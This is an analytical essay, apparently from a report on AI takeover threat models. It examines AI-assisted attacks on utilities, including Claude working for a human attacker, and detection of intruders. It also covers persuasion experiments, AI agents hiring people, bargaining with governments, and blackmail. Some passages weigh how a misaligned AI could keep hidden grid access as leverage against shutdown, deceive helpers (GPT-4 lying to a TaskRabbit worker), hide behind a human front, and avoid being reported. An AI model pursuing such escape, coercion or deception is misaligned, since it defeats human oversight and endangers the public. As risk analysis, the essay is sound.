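Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. The industrial security company Dragos examined over 350 files from the operation, mostly attack programs that AI had written. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data.

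The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server that linked the offices to the plant. It identified the server as probably an important target, though it had been told nothing about industrial systems. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and made many automated attempts to log in, all of which failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the plant's operational technology.

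So Claude helped the attacker through the office network and found the crossing, but failed to get across it. It also wrote and revised tools within hours that would traditionally have taken days or weeks. But a person had chosen the victim and given Claude the job. Dragos says that it has not seen AI attack real infrastructure autonomously, and that current models give attackers no new industrial capabilities. Dragos sells protection for industrial systems, so it has little reason to understate the danger.

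Another campaign targeted the controllers themselves. In August 2026 five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) reported in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that unnamed attackers were using AI to write programs, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, that could read and change the memory of Siemens controllers. The agencies think the attackers were mostly exploring and preparing for later disruption. They list damaged equipment and safety accidents among the possible effects, but do not report that either had happened.

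Two weeks earlier, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that the preparations were half of an attack and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". The Israeli water malware is a reason to doubt this, because its developers finished the code that spread it between computers but not the code that would have done the damage. However, AI may well make the second half easier, because it can explain unfamiliar equipment to people who have never worked in a plant.

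The physical effects that summer were modest. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports that hackers changed the water pressure in some American towns, where officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, without affecting the wider electricity supply. Outsiders don't know what kind of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached.

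In all of these cases, a human wanted the damage done. The cases show how well the defences of real utilities work, which no cyber range can show. But an AI working alone would have had to supply the persistence and judgement that the human attackers provided.

### Who would notice, and when

An intruder that wants to affect machinery usually has to spend some time on the network first, learning how the plant works. Defenders could stop the intruder most easily at this stage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models on networks resembling those of real companies and found that the models left warning signals when under pressure from defences. The models also missed less obvious ways in, and their results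 varied a lot between runs.

These findings may soon be out of date. If a test doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, the model has no incentive to avoid them, so the test can't show how well it could. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Axios that AI agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily triggering alerts.

Detection limits how many times an intruder can try. With a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt, as on Cooling Tower, and no penalty for failure, ten independent attempts would bring at least one success 97 per cent of the time. If each failure had an even chance of exposing the intruder and ending the campaign, the chance of succeeding before exposure would be no more than about 46 per cent, however many attempts it planned. A misaligned AI would have more to lose than a criminal gang, because exposure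 could lead its developers to shut down every copy.

Fewer than 10 per cent of the operational technology (OT) networks that control industrial equipment worldwide have any network monitoring, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. In 2025, 30 per cent of the incidents that Dragos responded to began with somebody suspecting that something was wrong, and in most of those cases nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. An AI might therefore be easier to catch in a company's office network, where companies have spent more on monitoring, than after it reaches the plant.

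Everyone notices when water stops flowing, even if they can't tell why, but attackers can sometimes hide the effects of an attack from the people best placed to see them. In the campaign against PLCs in the United States, Help Net Security reports, the FBI found that intruders had altered the data on operators' screens. An older sabotage program called fast16, whose main parts date from 2005, corrupted the results of engineering simulations without touching machinery, so engineers got wrong answers with no sign that anything was wrong. A subtle attack could go unnoticed for a long time, though people would notice a threat or a mass blackout.

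Defenders can use AI too. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested an AI defender against AI attackers that had succeeded in 41 to 100 per cent of cases on networks without an active defender. In a military scenario, the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a company scenario, it made the attacker take three times as long and cut the number of captured machines by 45 per cent. For two weeks, AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform, and it fixed a flaw that would have let intruders impersonate other users.

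Speed is one reason to use AI for defence. Booz Allen's *Reimagining cyber for a faster fight* describes an exercise in which an AI attack team took control of the whole network in six minutes, while a human security team needed 45 minutes to get from the first alert to a commander's approval to act. Booz Allen ran the exercise for one of its own products, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but slow approval chains are a problem in many organisations.

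Industrial systems will probably benefit less than offices from AI that finds flaws, because updating a controller can mean stopping the plant, and some old equipment will never receive an update. Defenders also have limited time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. Once someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody else can monitor or withdraw it. One of these models could attempt a complete attack on a cyber range for about $1.19, although it got less far than the best closed models.

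### How much damage, and how long it lasted

The best-known cyberattacks on infrastructure came from states with large budgets and plenty of time. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have created, damaged Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, around a tenth of those at the Natanz plant. Iran replaced them within months, and its output of enriched uranium rose during 2010, when researchers discovered Stuxnet.

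In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. The power was back within about six hours because staff drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand. The control systems took much longer to recover, so staff had to do some of the computers' work manually for months. A year later, a more automated attack on a substation near Kyiv cut off roughly a fifth of the city's power for a little over an hour. Investigators concluded that the attackers had probably also meant to cause lasting damage to equipment, but had made mistakes in that part of their program.

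Recovery in Ukraine was quick because the attackers had turned the power off without destroying the equipment, and because the staff still knew how to run the grid without computers. These conditions don't hold everywhere. A company can restart an undamaged pump in minutes, but replacing a large transformer can take a year or more, and many operators now depend heavily on automation. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, summarises a November 2026 report from the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. It cites a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours.

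The other 85 per cent would not necessarily go dark on the third day, because a utility that can't operate "fully" by hand may still provide some service. A water company that can't treat its usual volume manually, for example, may still be able to supply hospitals and standpipes. Still, the figure suggests that manual operation is a way to get through a short attack. An intruder who could keep coming back for weeks would wear down the crews as well as the machines, though no cyberattack on a power grid has yet done that.

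### What an AI could get by breaking things

The tests and the attacks on utilities make disruption look feasible, at least against poorly protected sites. A model like those that solved Zero Energy could probably get through many office networks, and the laboratory results suggest that it could sometimes reach the machinery. Better models should be able to attack more sites at once, which would make repair harder because neighbouring utilities would need their own crews and spare parts.

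Disrupting infrastructure does sometimes let attackers coerce its owners. In May 2021 criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. They never reached the machinery, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted after five days. An AI could perhaps extort money in the same way and use it to hire people.

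Giving in to an AI would be much harder for a government than paying a ransom is for a company. Criminals want to take the money and leave, but a misaligned AI would presumably demand to be left running or given more computing power, and every concession would put it in a stronger position to demand more. Nobody could verify that it had removed its hidden access to the grid. People can also endure severe blackouts when they think the alternative is worse. From October 2022 onwards, Russian missiles and drones repeatedly wrecked Ukrainian power stations, doing far more damage than any cyberattack has, and Ukraine kept fighting.

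An AI might gain more from keeping hidden access to infrastructure than from using it to cause a blackout. It could threaten to cause damage in many places if its developers tried to switch it off. This threat would be more credible than most, because an AI that is about to be shut down has little left to lose. But it would also prompt every operator in the country to disconnect systems and search for intrusions, and each foothold they found would weaken the threat. The AI would have to be confident that they couldn't find enough footholds in time. Governments might also conclude that an AI capable of making such a threat was too dangerous to leave running, even if shutting it down meant suffering the damage.

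Command is harder to gain. An intruder who controls a water company's PLCs can start and stop its pumps but still depends on the crew, who can pull out the network cable once they discover the intrusion. The altered screens in the American campaign suggest that an AI could also direct some of the operators' work without their knowing it, because operators who trust false readings will do what those readings call for. But the AI could only get them to do what they would normally do in the conditions shown on the screen, and its influence would end when somebody checked a gauge by hand. An AI that the plant's owners had appointed to run it would have far more secure command without having to break in.

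The AI's own need for electricity adds to these problems. It could avoid blacking out its data centres by attacking a distant region. But the people best placed to shut it down, such as its developers and the staff who look after its processors, often live and work on the same grid as the processors, so cutting their power would tend to disrupt its own supply. Most large data centres have backup generators, commonly with a day or two of fuel. A 100-megawatt site running on diesel would burn roughly 650,000 litres a day, or about twenty road tankers, so running for longer would depend on drivers being willing to deliver more.

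An AI in that position might still gain something from a blackout. Steinhardt's vignette, in which the AI cuts power and communications before people can act against it, relies on the resulting confusion. A day of confusion would help if the AI had another plan it could complete in that time. Without one, the AI would turn the people who lost power against it while still needing some of them to deliver diesel.

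## Persuading, hiring and threatening people

An AI that needed diesel for a data centre could get a tanker driver to bring it in several ways. It could convince the driver that a nearby hospital was about to lose power, pay the usual rate, or threaten to reveal one of the driver's secrets. It could also offer the fuel company something in return for regular deliveries, such as better route-planning software. Any of these might work, but a driver under threat knows that there is an enemy and may go to the police, while one who is paid the usual rate has no reason to wonder who placed the order.

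The evidence on persuasion, payment, bargaining and threats is uneven. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on about a hundred thousand people. Data on AI agents that hire people come mainly from one website. The claim that an AI could bargain with people or threaten them is based on history and argument.

### What the persuasion experiments found

In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4 could lastingly weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that the same model could out-argue human opponents in short online debates when it had a few personal details about the listener. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because other experiments have used newer models, more people and stronger human opponents.

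*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with people at steering quiz takers towards a right or wrong answer, and offered the people money for doing so.

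In 2026, studies tested AI against stronger opponents and measured more practical outcomes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) matched AI against ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers, with cash prizes for the most persuasive. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) tested whether a conversation with AI could get people to give money or sign a real petition with their name and email address.

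| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Effect just after the conversation | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues: 707 political issues | 76,977 | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on average | 36 to 42 per cent of it left after a month |
| Lin and colleagues: three elections | About 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians, 2,118 Poles | Their own earlier answers | Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris; opposing voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 | About a third of the American shift left after a month, by one estimate |
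| Liu and colleagues: quiz | 1,242 | Human persuaders with cash incentives | People followed the AI 67.5 per cent of the time and humans 59.9 per cent | Weakened with repetition |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: contest with experts | 6,923 | Five groups of human persuaders | 13.9 points for AI, 4.7 to 9.7 for the human groups | 1.9 points for AI and 0.4 for humans after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: petitions | 14,779 | A neutral chat with an AI | Signing rose by 12.8 points in one study and 19.7 in another | – |

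The AI beat the experts largely by writing faster. The models sent about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

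This advantage may not carry over to speech. On a phone call, an AI can talk no faster than its listener can follow, so it would probably be about as persuasive to a grid operator as a very good human debater. That would still be useful to an AI that can hold thousands of conversations at once.

An AI would not need to know much about the people it was trying to persuade. In the 2025 study of political issues, tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Training for persuasion helped more, and made a small open model about as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Interactive messages were not clearly better either, which is harder to reconcile with the other study, where a conversation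 moved people 41 to 52 per cent further than a 200-word message did. The value of a conversation may depend on how much information the AI fits into it.

People with settled views are harder to persuade. The American effects were much smaller than the Canadian and Polish ones, perhaps because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.51 points, while Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, told Science in Poland it was 2.3. In the contest with experts, the AI's lead over humans was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. An engineer who has run the same plant for twenty years would presumably be hard to persuade about that plant.

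Most of the effect also fades. Lin and colleagues estimate that for every point a person moved straight after the conversation, about a third of a point remained more than a month later. That estimate is a correlation. A more convincing direct comparison, between people who had talked to opposing chatbots, suggested that about a quarter of the effect on candidate preference remained, but the follow-up sample was too small to distinguish that from no effect. In the contest with experts, which had a longer follow-up, a shift of 12.9 points shrank to 1.9. An AI therefore could not rely on a single conversation to secure somebody's help a year later.

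### From a changed opinion to a risky act

An AI that changes a person's opinion may still not get them to act. In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Filling a conversation with facts was among the best ways to change opinions, but it produced fewer signatures than any other strategy in the second study. The increase in signing came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause.

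The effects looked weaker when the act took more effort. In one task, people could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. A persuasive conversation added an average of 2.3 clicks, but the increase was no longer statistically significant when Hackenburg and colleagues left out a petition about child poverty.

In the contest with experts, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more than a control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more. Four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), which compares AI-written and human-written donation appeals, calls giving costly because it goes beyond the "cheap talk" of stating an attitude.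 That is fair, but an extra 21p out of an unexpected pound is a very small cost.

An experiment in which an AI actually asked people to break the law or risk their jobs would have trouble getting ethics approval. Existing results suggest few people would agree. Whether a few would be enough depends on whom the AI needs. Suppose one person in 10,000 would take a serious risk for a chatbot. An AI that talked to a million people would find about 100 of them, which might be plenty for renting property or buying equipment. But if it needed one of the 20 technicians who could restart a particular substation, the chance that at least one would agree would be about 0.2 per cent.

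The AI also has to get people to talk to it. Researchers paid the participants in these experiments, and those in Lin's study knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). David Rand, a senior author of both that study and the one on 707 political issues, said in Waldron's article that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) adds that people in ordinary life hear competing messages and can ignore any of them. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a misaligned model that already ran a popular one would have an audience. It would lose that audience if it escaped to a server of its own.

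Deception can get people to act without changing their opinions. In early 2024, fraudsters used fake video of senior colleagues to trick a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup into transferring about $25 million. The employee thought the transfers were part of the job. Humans planned that fraud, but an AI that could convincingly impersonate head office would have a similar opportunity. Experiments on political opinions are a poor guide to how often such deception would succeed.

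### People who are attached to a chatbot

The experiments paired strangers for a few minutes, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. Many people have now talked to the same chatbot for months. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

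GPT-4o is probably the clearest case so far of a model that users campaigned for. They seem to have acted out of attachment, not because the model had a plan to survive. Most of what they did, such as posting messages, signing petitions and cancelling subscriptions, also took little effort.

A few people have risked much more. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, published conversations with it and looked for a lawyer to represent it. Google suspended and then dismissed him. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot that had encouraged the plan. Chail was psychotic at the time and had tried to get close to the royal family before using the app, so the chatbot probably strengthened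 an intention he already had.

These cases fit the petition result, in which conversations mainly persuaded people who were already sympathetic. Neither person would have been much use to an AI for long, because Lemoine lost access to LaMDA soon after speaking up for it and police arrested Chail at the castle.

A misaligned AI might gain more from a long relationship with the people who oversee it. In AI 2027, Agent-5 wins over its oversight committee by giving excellent advice. The quiz experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would work, since the model's influence faded as people found it unreliable. But Liu and colleagues had instructed the model to mislead people on about half of the questions, and people still followed it to the wrong answer 46 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for human persuaders. An AI that had given good advice for a year would not have the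 same record of unreliability, and its overseers might act on one piece of bad advice before they discovered what was wrong with it.

### Paying people

An AI that hires people does not have to change their opinions. In tests before its release in 2023, and with some help from researchers, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve an online puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight.

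Three years later, in February 2026, RentAHuman opened as a site where AI agents can hire people for tasks such as making deliveries, taking photographs or attending events. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that the site's founders built it in a day and a half with AI coding tools, and that workers receive their pay in cryptocurrency. An agent can search the workers' profiles, choose somebody with the right skills in the right place, and message them.

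The site attracted a lot of publicity, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, according to the platform. There was far less work, at least at the start. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every public job post on 20 February and found 303. Of these, 37 were marked "completed", but 35 of the 37 recorded no worker. The posts offered 12,049 places for workers, of which 295 (about 2.4 per cent) were filled. Most of the filled places were in nine posts, mainly for social-media campaigns. The paper also describes the 295 as posts with at least one worker, but this must be a mistake, because 168 of the 303 posts were still open.

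It is hard to say how many of the employers were AI systems. About a third of the posts (99) came through software channels instead of the website. One of these, from an agent called Clawdia, asked for an urgent delivery, but Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person was operating Clawdia. heise online's *Rent a human* confirms that both people and AI agents post jobs there, and that some of the jobs are nonsense.

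Journalists who tried to find work there had little luck. Reece Rogers of Wired offered to work for $20 an hour, less than half the site's default rate, and earned nothing in two days, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Futurism took this as a sign that the platform mostly served to make AI agents look more effective than they are. The founder's own figures also suggest little paid activity. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* lists 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user per month.

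The site's 303 posts drew 50,953 applications, over four for every place, although the median job paid only $25. Applicants could not reliably tell whether an employer was human, because the platform labelled almost all of them as human, including all 99 that had used software channels. A misaligned AI with money to spend would therefore probably find willing workers for small, harmless-looking jobs, though they would have less reason to trust it than to trust a familiar company. One of the researchers applied for a job on the site, did the required task and was never paid.

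An AI also has to manage the people it hires. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claude could pay people by the hour to restock the shelves, but they were the Andon Labs staff who had set up the test. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into giving them discounts. Current models are much more capable, so this failure is weak evidence of how well one would run a shop now.

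Many people already take instructions from a computer at work. An app tells a courier which meal to collect and where to take it, and a scanner tells a warehouse worker which shelf to visit next. Human managers set the rules, but a courier may go for weeks without speaking to one. If an AI took control of such a system, or was put in charge by its owners, the workers would already be used to following the software's instructions. This would be *AI-directed human labour*, in which people do physical work on an AI's instructions.

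The AI would control those workers only within limits. Most couriers would refuse to fight the police, and many would quit if the wages stopped. Paying them would also be expensive. Employing 1,000 people for 40 hours a week at $25 an hour costs $1 million a week, and an economy that could sustain an AI would need vastly more people than that.

### Bargaining with companies and states

Some bargains would look like ordinary business. Companies routinely rent servers to strangers and build warehouses for them, so an AI with money and a legal identity could acquire a lot of equipment by contract. Things that are not normally for sale, such as territory or protection from the police, would be harder to get.

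In his conversation with Patel, Shulman suggests that a misaligned AI could trade technology for workers, buildings and somewhere to make robots. If the United States and its allies led in AI, the system could approach a country that had fallen behind and offer it the knowledge to catch up. It could hand over something useful at once to prove that the offer was genuine. If the government hesitated, the AI could point out that another government might accept.

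Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army, but he could imagine an AI disguising itself as a human criminal group that wanted a server farm. Shulman expected the AI to have plenty of arguments. It could say that it had never agreed to obey its makers, that it was not hostile to humans, and that treating its partners well afterwards would take very little of its resources. Some of these claims might be true, and its partners could not easily check them.

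Shulman's case is stronger because an AI would have many possible partners. If each of ten governments had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, and they decided independently, the chance that all ten would refuse would be only 35 per cent. They would not decide independently, however, because the other nine would have good reason to warn, pay or attack a government that was about to accept. The government most willing to help might also have the least to offer. North Korea, one of Shulman's examples, has a large army but is short of electricity and cannot make advanced processors.

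Neither side would have much reason to trust the other. The AI would give valuable knowledge to people who might then switch it off, and the government would strengthen a partner that might soon no longer need it. A promise is less credible when the party making it is about to become much stronger, which is also one of the standard explanations for why countries fight wars instead of settling. The two sides could reduce the risk by exchanging a little at a time, but this would slow the AI down and give other countries more time to notice.

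Shulman's precedent is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later took the Aztec capital with an army made up mostly of local people. In Shulman's account, better weapons let the Spanish win local battles, so groups that disliked Aztec rule formed a coalition around them. After the victory, those allies gradually lost their own independence. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay also covers Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Albuquerque's case is useful because the Portuguese, unlike the Spanish in Mexico and Peru, did not bring devastating new diseases to the region.

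The comparison shows how intelligent people might help an outsider gain power. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, had been at war with the Aztecs for decades, and the Spanish gave them a chance to win. They could not have known what Spain would later do across the continent. Their choice did not turn out badly at first, since Spain let them run many of their own affairs and excused them from some of the burdens it placed on others. A government that had lost patience with a powerful neighbour might reason as the Tlaxcalans did. But its officials would know how the Spanish conquest ended, and many would also have heard warnings about AI takeover.

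Cortés also had advantages that an AI might lack. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spanish out of their capital and killed hundreds of them. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, and ships brought more men and horses. A smallpox epidemic then killed a large part of the Aztec population. An AI could retreat by copying itself to an ally's computers, but only if the ally had enough suitable ones.

Famous conquests are also a biased sample. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528, and only four members of the expedition are known to have survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out against Spain until 1697.

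Shulman thinks an AI might need fewer allies than Cortés did, because it could make each one much more effective. In the wars against Iraq, better sensors and guided weapons helped the United States inflict far heavier losses than it suffered. AI might similarly improve the aim and coordination of an ally's existing forces, until attacking that ally became too dangerous. Patel replied that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had outlasted the United States with old weapons. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position, but that ethical, legal and reputational constraints kept them from easily suppressing an insurgency. Shulman thinks an AI that controlled a territory would be much better at suppressing one, because it could monitor everybody through their phones' cameras and microphones.

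These military gains would come only after somebody accepted the deal, and they would take time. Karnofsky's AIs face a similar problem when they have bought a headquarters but cannot yet defend it. A country that openly worked with a misaligned AI would give its rivals a reason to strike early. A secret partnership might last longer, but the construction of large data centres and robot factories would be hard to hide from satellites.

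### Threats

An AI that cannot buy somebody's help may be able to extort it. Shulman suggests that a system with deep access to computer networks could learn a leader's secrets and movements, then threaten that leader while offering rewards for cooperating. At the extreme, an AI able to make mass-casualty weapons could bargain with governments as a nuclear power does.

Patel objected that a government would understand that giving in meant losing power to the AI for good. Shulman replied that its leaders would weigh certain disaster now against demands that might prove bearable, and might give in to gain time, hoping to catch up later. That seems plausible for leaders who are isolated and frightened, but less so for a government that can consult its allies and its own security services.

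A threat works best when the AI needs one quick act from somebody who has no time to ask for advice. Threats are a poor way to run a factory, because frightened workers can work slowly, make deliberate mistakes or tell someone what is happening, and an AI without guards on the site would have trouble stopping them. Once the AI has published a secret, it can no longer use that secret for blackmail. If an AI used threats widely, many people would know about it and have a strong motive to see it shut down.

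### Who might report it

Anyone an AI deals with might report it to the authorities. If each of 100 helpers has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that none does is about 37 per cent. With 500 helpers, it is less than 1 per cent. But people report things only if they think something is wrong. Someone who is threatened knows from the start that something is wrong, while a courier given an ordinary parcel has no reason to suspect anything. People an AI has won over to its cause may not want to report it, but they may attract attention by arguing for that cause in public.

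A company could hide the AI even from people who deal with the company every day. Forty years ago, according to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned that a company might one day have no humans in it without outsiders noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. Its suppliers would still have invoices, and its bank would still have to know who owned it, but both might be satisfied with a human director who signed whatever the AI produced.

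People are not very good at detecting when a persuader is deceiving them. In the contest with experts, how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues add that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. An AI might therefore be open about being an AI and hide only its aim.

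Someone who can see many conversations at once has a better chance of noticing that an AI is manipulating people. If a popular chatbot began pushing millions of users in the same direction, its developer would have the transcripts, but somebody would have to look for the pattern. If the AI were running on servers it controlled, the developer would not have the transcripts.

Hiring also leaves records. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 job posts on RentAHuman, with only one false alarm, but the platform had no such checks. Artificial Studio (2026) reports that the researcher Christopher Helm found the platform's internal data without password protection, then downloaded and analysed it. Outsiders learned quite a lot about the site within weeks. But rules that look for known kinds of abuse would probably miss a misaligned AI that paid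 for ordinary deliveries. If they did catch something, investigators would most likely look for a human criminal first.

An AI could do all of this with existing hardware, and it could start hiring people as soon as it had money and a way to contact them. At least for small jobs, RentAHuman's cryptocurrency payments weaken Patel's earlier objection that somebody has to open a bank account in person. A large payroll would be harder to hide from exchanges, banks and tax authorities.

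People are slow compared with software. A courier takes hours to cross a city, an official may take months to trust an adviser, and a government could take even longer to agree to a deal. Waiting that long would be risky for the AI. It could avoid much of the delay if its developers or their customers had already put it in charge of buying supplies or assigning shifts. It would then have a budget and an official account, and the people carrying out its orders would correctly believe they were working for the company.

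## Commanding robots, vehicles and drones already in use

The main advantage of robots for a misaligned AI is that they keep working whoever sends their commands, while human workers may stop once they learn that their orders come from an AI. With enough machines, an AI would have less need to persuade, pay or frighten people. But most industrial robots are fixed in place, and the most common military drones fly for well under an hour.

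### Counting the machines

Five million industrial robots were operating in factories in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. More than 600,000 were new that year, 59 per cent of them in China, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Most industrial robots are arms that weld, paint or move parts. They run on mains power, and the largest can lift more than a tonne. Their commands usually come from a controller inside the plant, so an intruder would face much the same barriers as one trying to reach a water company's pumps. A hijacked arm could wreck a production line or kill somebody within reach, but it could not leave the plant to guard a data centre.

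Humanoid robots can at least walk or roll to where they are needed, but nobody is sure how many there are. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) cites the research firm IDC's figure of nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, over five times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives other estimates for the same period, ranging from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) describes an industry report with a still higher figure, over 40,000. Even 40,000 would be less than 1 per cent of the number of industrial robots.

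Few of the new humanoids do heavy work. The research firm Counterpoint found that over 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research, education or collecting training data (杨, 2026, *2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*). Manufacturing accounted for 13 per cent, or about 2,900 machines by Counterpoint's count, and warehousing for 5 per cent. One of the best-selling models, Unitree's G1, is about 1.3 metres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms and runs for roughly two hours on a charge. Each of its arms can lift only two or three kilograms. An AI that seized a few hundred of them could cause disruption in a shopping centre, but it would struggle to hold a building against the police.

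Driverless taxis are heavier and faster. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, has about 4,000 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Onboard software drives each car, Waymo's servers send it destinations, and remote staff advise it in confusing situations.

Military drones are the only machines in this section built to use force, and they are the most numerous. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Deliveries through the defence ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). That is a rise of almost 270 per cent, not the 370 per cent in the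 headline, and it covers only what the agency bought. Most of these drones are small and fly only once. Long-range drones, which can reach targets deep inside Russia, are much scarcer. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts production at about 300 a day.

| Machine | Who gives the orders | Need for a network link | Working time without people | Force |
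|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | A controller that engineers have programmed | Usually only inside the plant | Hours or days, until parts run out or something breaks | Deadly, but only within reach |
| Humanoid | An operator, a stored routine or an on-board model | Varies; often for updates | About two hours for a small model | Slight |
| Driverless taxi | On-board software drives; the company sets destinations | For destinations and help | Less than a day | That of a two-tonne car |
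| Small attack drone | Usually a pilot | Radio or cable, sometimes until the final approach | About 20 minutes, after people have armed and launched it | Can kill people and destroy vehicles |
| Long-range drone | Planners who set its route before launch | Not always | Several hours | Can damage buildings and industrial plants |

Drone flights are short, so even a large yearly supply can keep only a small number in the air continuously. If Ukraine launched a year's supply of 10 million drones at an even rate and each flew for 20 minutes, about 380 would be in the air at any moment. An army can save drones up and launch thousands together, but it then needs enough people to carry them forward, fit the batteries and warheads, and launch them.

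### How many taxis could drive at once

Waymo publishes little about its fleet, but California requires it to report its rides, so outsiders can estimate how many of its cars could move at the same time.

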